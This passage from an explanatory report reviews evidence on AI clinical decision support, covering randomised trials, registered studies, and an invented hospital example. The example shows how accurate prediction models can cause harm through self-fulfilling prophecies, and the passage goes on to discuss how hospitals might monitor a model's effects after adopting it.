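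Reviewers also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. Notes written with the software were more likely to contain an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* bases its headline on this result, but the measures of what patients received support it less well. The researchers found no difference in correct antibiotic use (odds ratio 0.86, interval 0.48 to 1.55), incorrect prescribing of malaria drugs, or starting treatment for high blood pressure.

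### Trials of learned treatment recommenders

As of December 2026, no completed randomised trial of a learned treatment recommender appears to have used survival as its main outcome. The reviews that looked for such trials found trials of systems that give warnings or predictions instead.

Taj and colleagues searched five databases up to the end of May 2026 for AI decision support in general adult medicine, excluding closed intensive-care units. They found nine studies with a comparison group, six of them randomised. Of the randomised trials, only the electrocardiogram alert trial had mortality as its primary outcome. Three non-randomised studies also reported fewer deaths, but their designs are weaker. In one, patients with sepsis were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the software's alert within three hours. Clinicians may confirm alerts faster when the diagnosis is clear or the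 ward is well staffed, so this comparison has much the same weakness as comparing patients whose treatment matched a rule with those whose treatment did not.

*Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo, Ruiz-Cacho and colleagues, 2026) found ten randomised trials up to November 2025, with about 100,000 patients. Five tested AI and five tested other decision-support software. Two trials reported lower mortality, one with a model that predicts sepsis and the other with a machine-learning early-warning system, but neither system chose treatments. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (Żerdziński, Janiec and colleagues, 2025), an overview of 34 reviews, found no evidence that hospitals use AI decision support as a routine, regulated part of intensive care.

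The registered studies will not fill the gap soon. The closest is *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes*, a trial planned by the MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup. It would include 1,000 intensive-care patients in the United States, and admitting doctors in one group would receive a diagnosis and suggested treatments from ChatGPT-5. The registry lists the trial as not yet recruiting, although its planned start was January 2026.

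The trial's main outcome is medical errors, with 90-day mortality as a secondary one. With 500 patients per arm, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to about 13%, but suggestions at admission are likely to bring a much smaller benefit. ChatGPT-5 is also a general-purpose language model, not a rule fitted to past patients' outcomes.

The University of Pennsylvania's *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-Based Clinical Decision Support for Sepsis and ARDS* registers another randomised study, which includes patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The study uses a survey to compare the AI's treatment recommendations with clinicians' decisions, so it measures opinions about treatment, not survival. The AI Clinician's developers planned a large trial after XP2, but it does not appear to have started. A 2026 review of AI in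 sepsis care, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, advises doctors to treat the output of most such algorithms as hypotheses.

### After a hospital adopts a rule

Once doctors act on a system's advice, the hospital's new records reflect the effects of that advice as well as of the illness. Hospitals usually monitor a prediction model by checking that it is still accurate, as pharmaphorum's *Why relying on AI outcome models may not be a good idea* notes. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that this check can miss harm. Some models harm patients when doctors use them for decisions but still rank patients well afterwards, because the harm makes the predictions come true. The lung cancer model in the first section, whose pessimistic predictions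 led doctors to withhold radiotherapy, is an example.

The same thing can happen at the invented hospital. Suppose it adopts a model that predicts survival from severity. The model gives each severe patient a 58% chance of surviving the year and each mild patient a 91% chance, which are the survival rates in the hospital's records. The table shows how three ways of using these predictions would change survival and the model's C-index.

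| How doctors use the model | Survival | C-index |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (current practice) | 74.5% | 0.72 |
| Give the drug only to mild patients | 72.5% | 0.78 |
| Give the drug only to severe patients | 75% | 0.70 |
| Give the drug to everyone | 77.5% | 0.75 |

When doctors believe that severe patients are past helping, and so give the drug only to mild patients, 20 more patients per 1,000 die, but the model's C-index rises from 0.72 to 0.78. It rises because more severe patients die without the drug, as the model predicted, and more mild patients live with it. When doctors give the drug only to severe patients, five more patients per 1,000 survive, but the C-index falls to 0.70. A hospital that judged the model by its C-index would keep the harmful practice and might abandon the helpful one.

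Calibration, the match between predicted and observed survival rates, also doesn't show whether a model benefits patients. When only mild patients get the drug, 50% of severe patients survive instead of the predicted 58%, and 95% of mild patients instead of 91%. When everyone gets it, the figures are 60% and 95%. The predictions are wrong in both cases, but in the second, both groups survive more often than predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for decisions, because using it has not changed patients' outcomes.

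Adopting a harmful rule also removes the evidence that could correct it. If every doctor follows "treat only mild", every mild patient gets the drug and no severe patient does. The records then lack overlap, so no later analysis of them, including retraining the system, can reveal that the drug raises survival among severe patients by 10 points. If doctors override the rule for a few patients, they will choose patients they consider unusual, so comparing those patients with the rest is again confounded.

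Comparing deaths before and after a hospital introduces the system is better than monitoring accuracy, but other things change over the same period, such as staffing and the mix of patients. A hospital group can instead introduce the system at one hospital after another and compare those that have it with those still waiting. In a US study that Taj and colleagues reviewed, 19 hospitals introduced an early-warning system in this way, and patients who triggered an alert were 16% less likely to die within 30 days at hospitals where the system was running. The hospitals that went first may have been better prepared, though, and choosing the order at random would have removed that doubt.

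A hospital can also keep a small randomised comparison running after adoption by withholding the advice from a random tenth of patients. Because the groups are unequal, detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 19% would take about 137,000 patients, compared with 49,300 for equal groups. A large hospital network could reach that number in a few years. The patients without advice would also keep some overlap in its records, meaning that similar patients would still receive different treatments.
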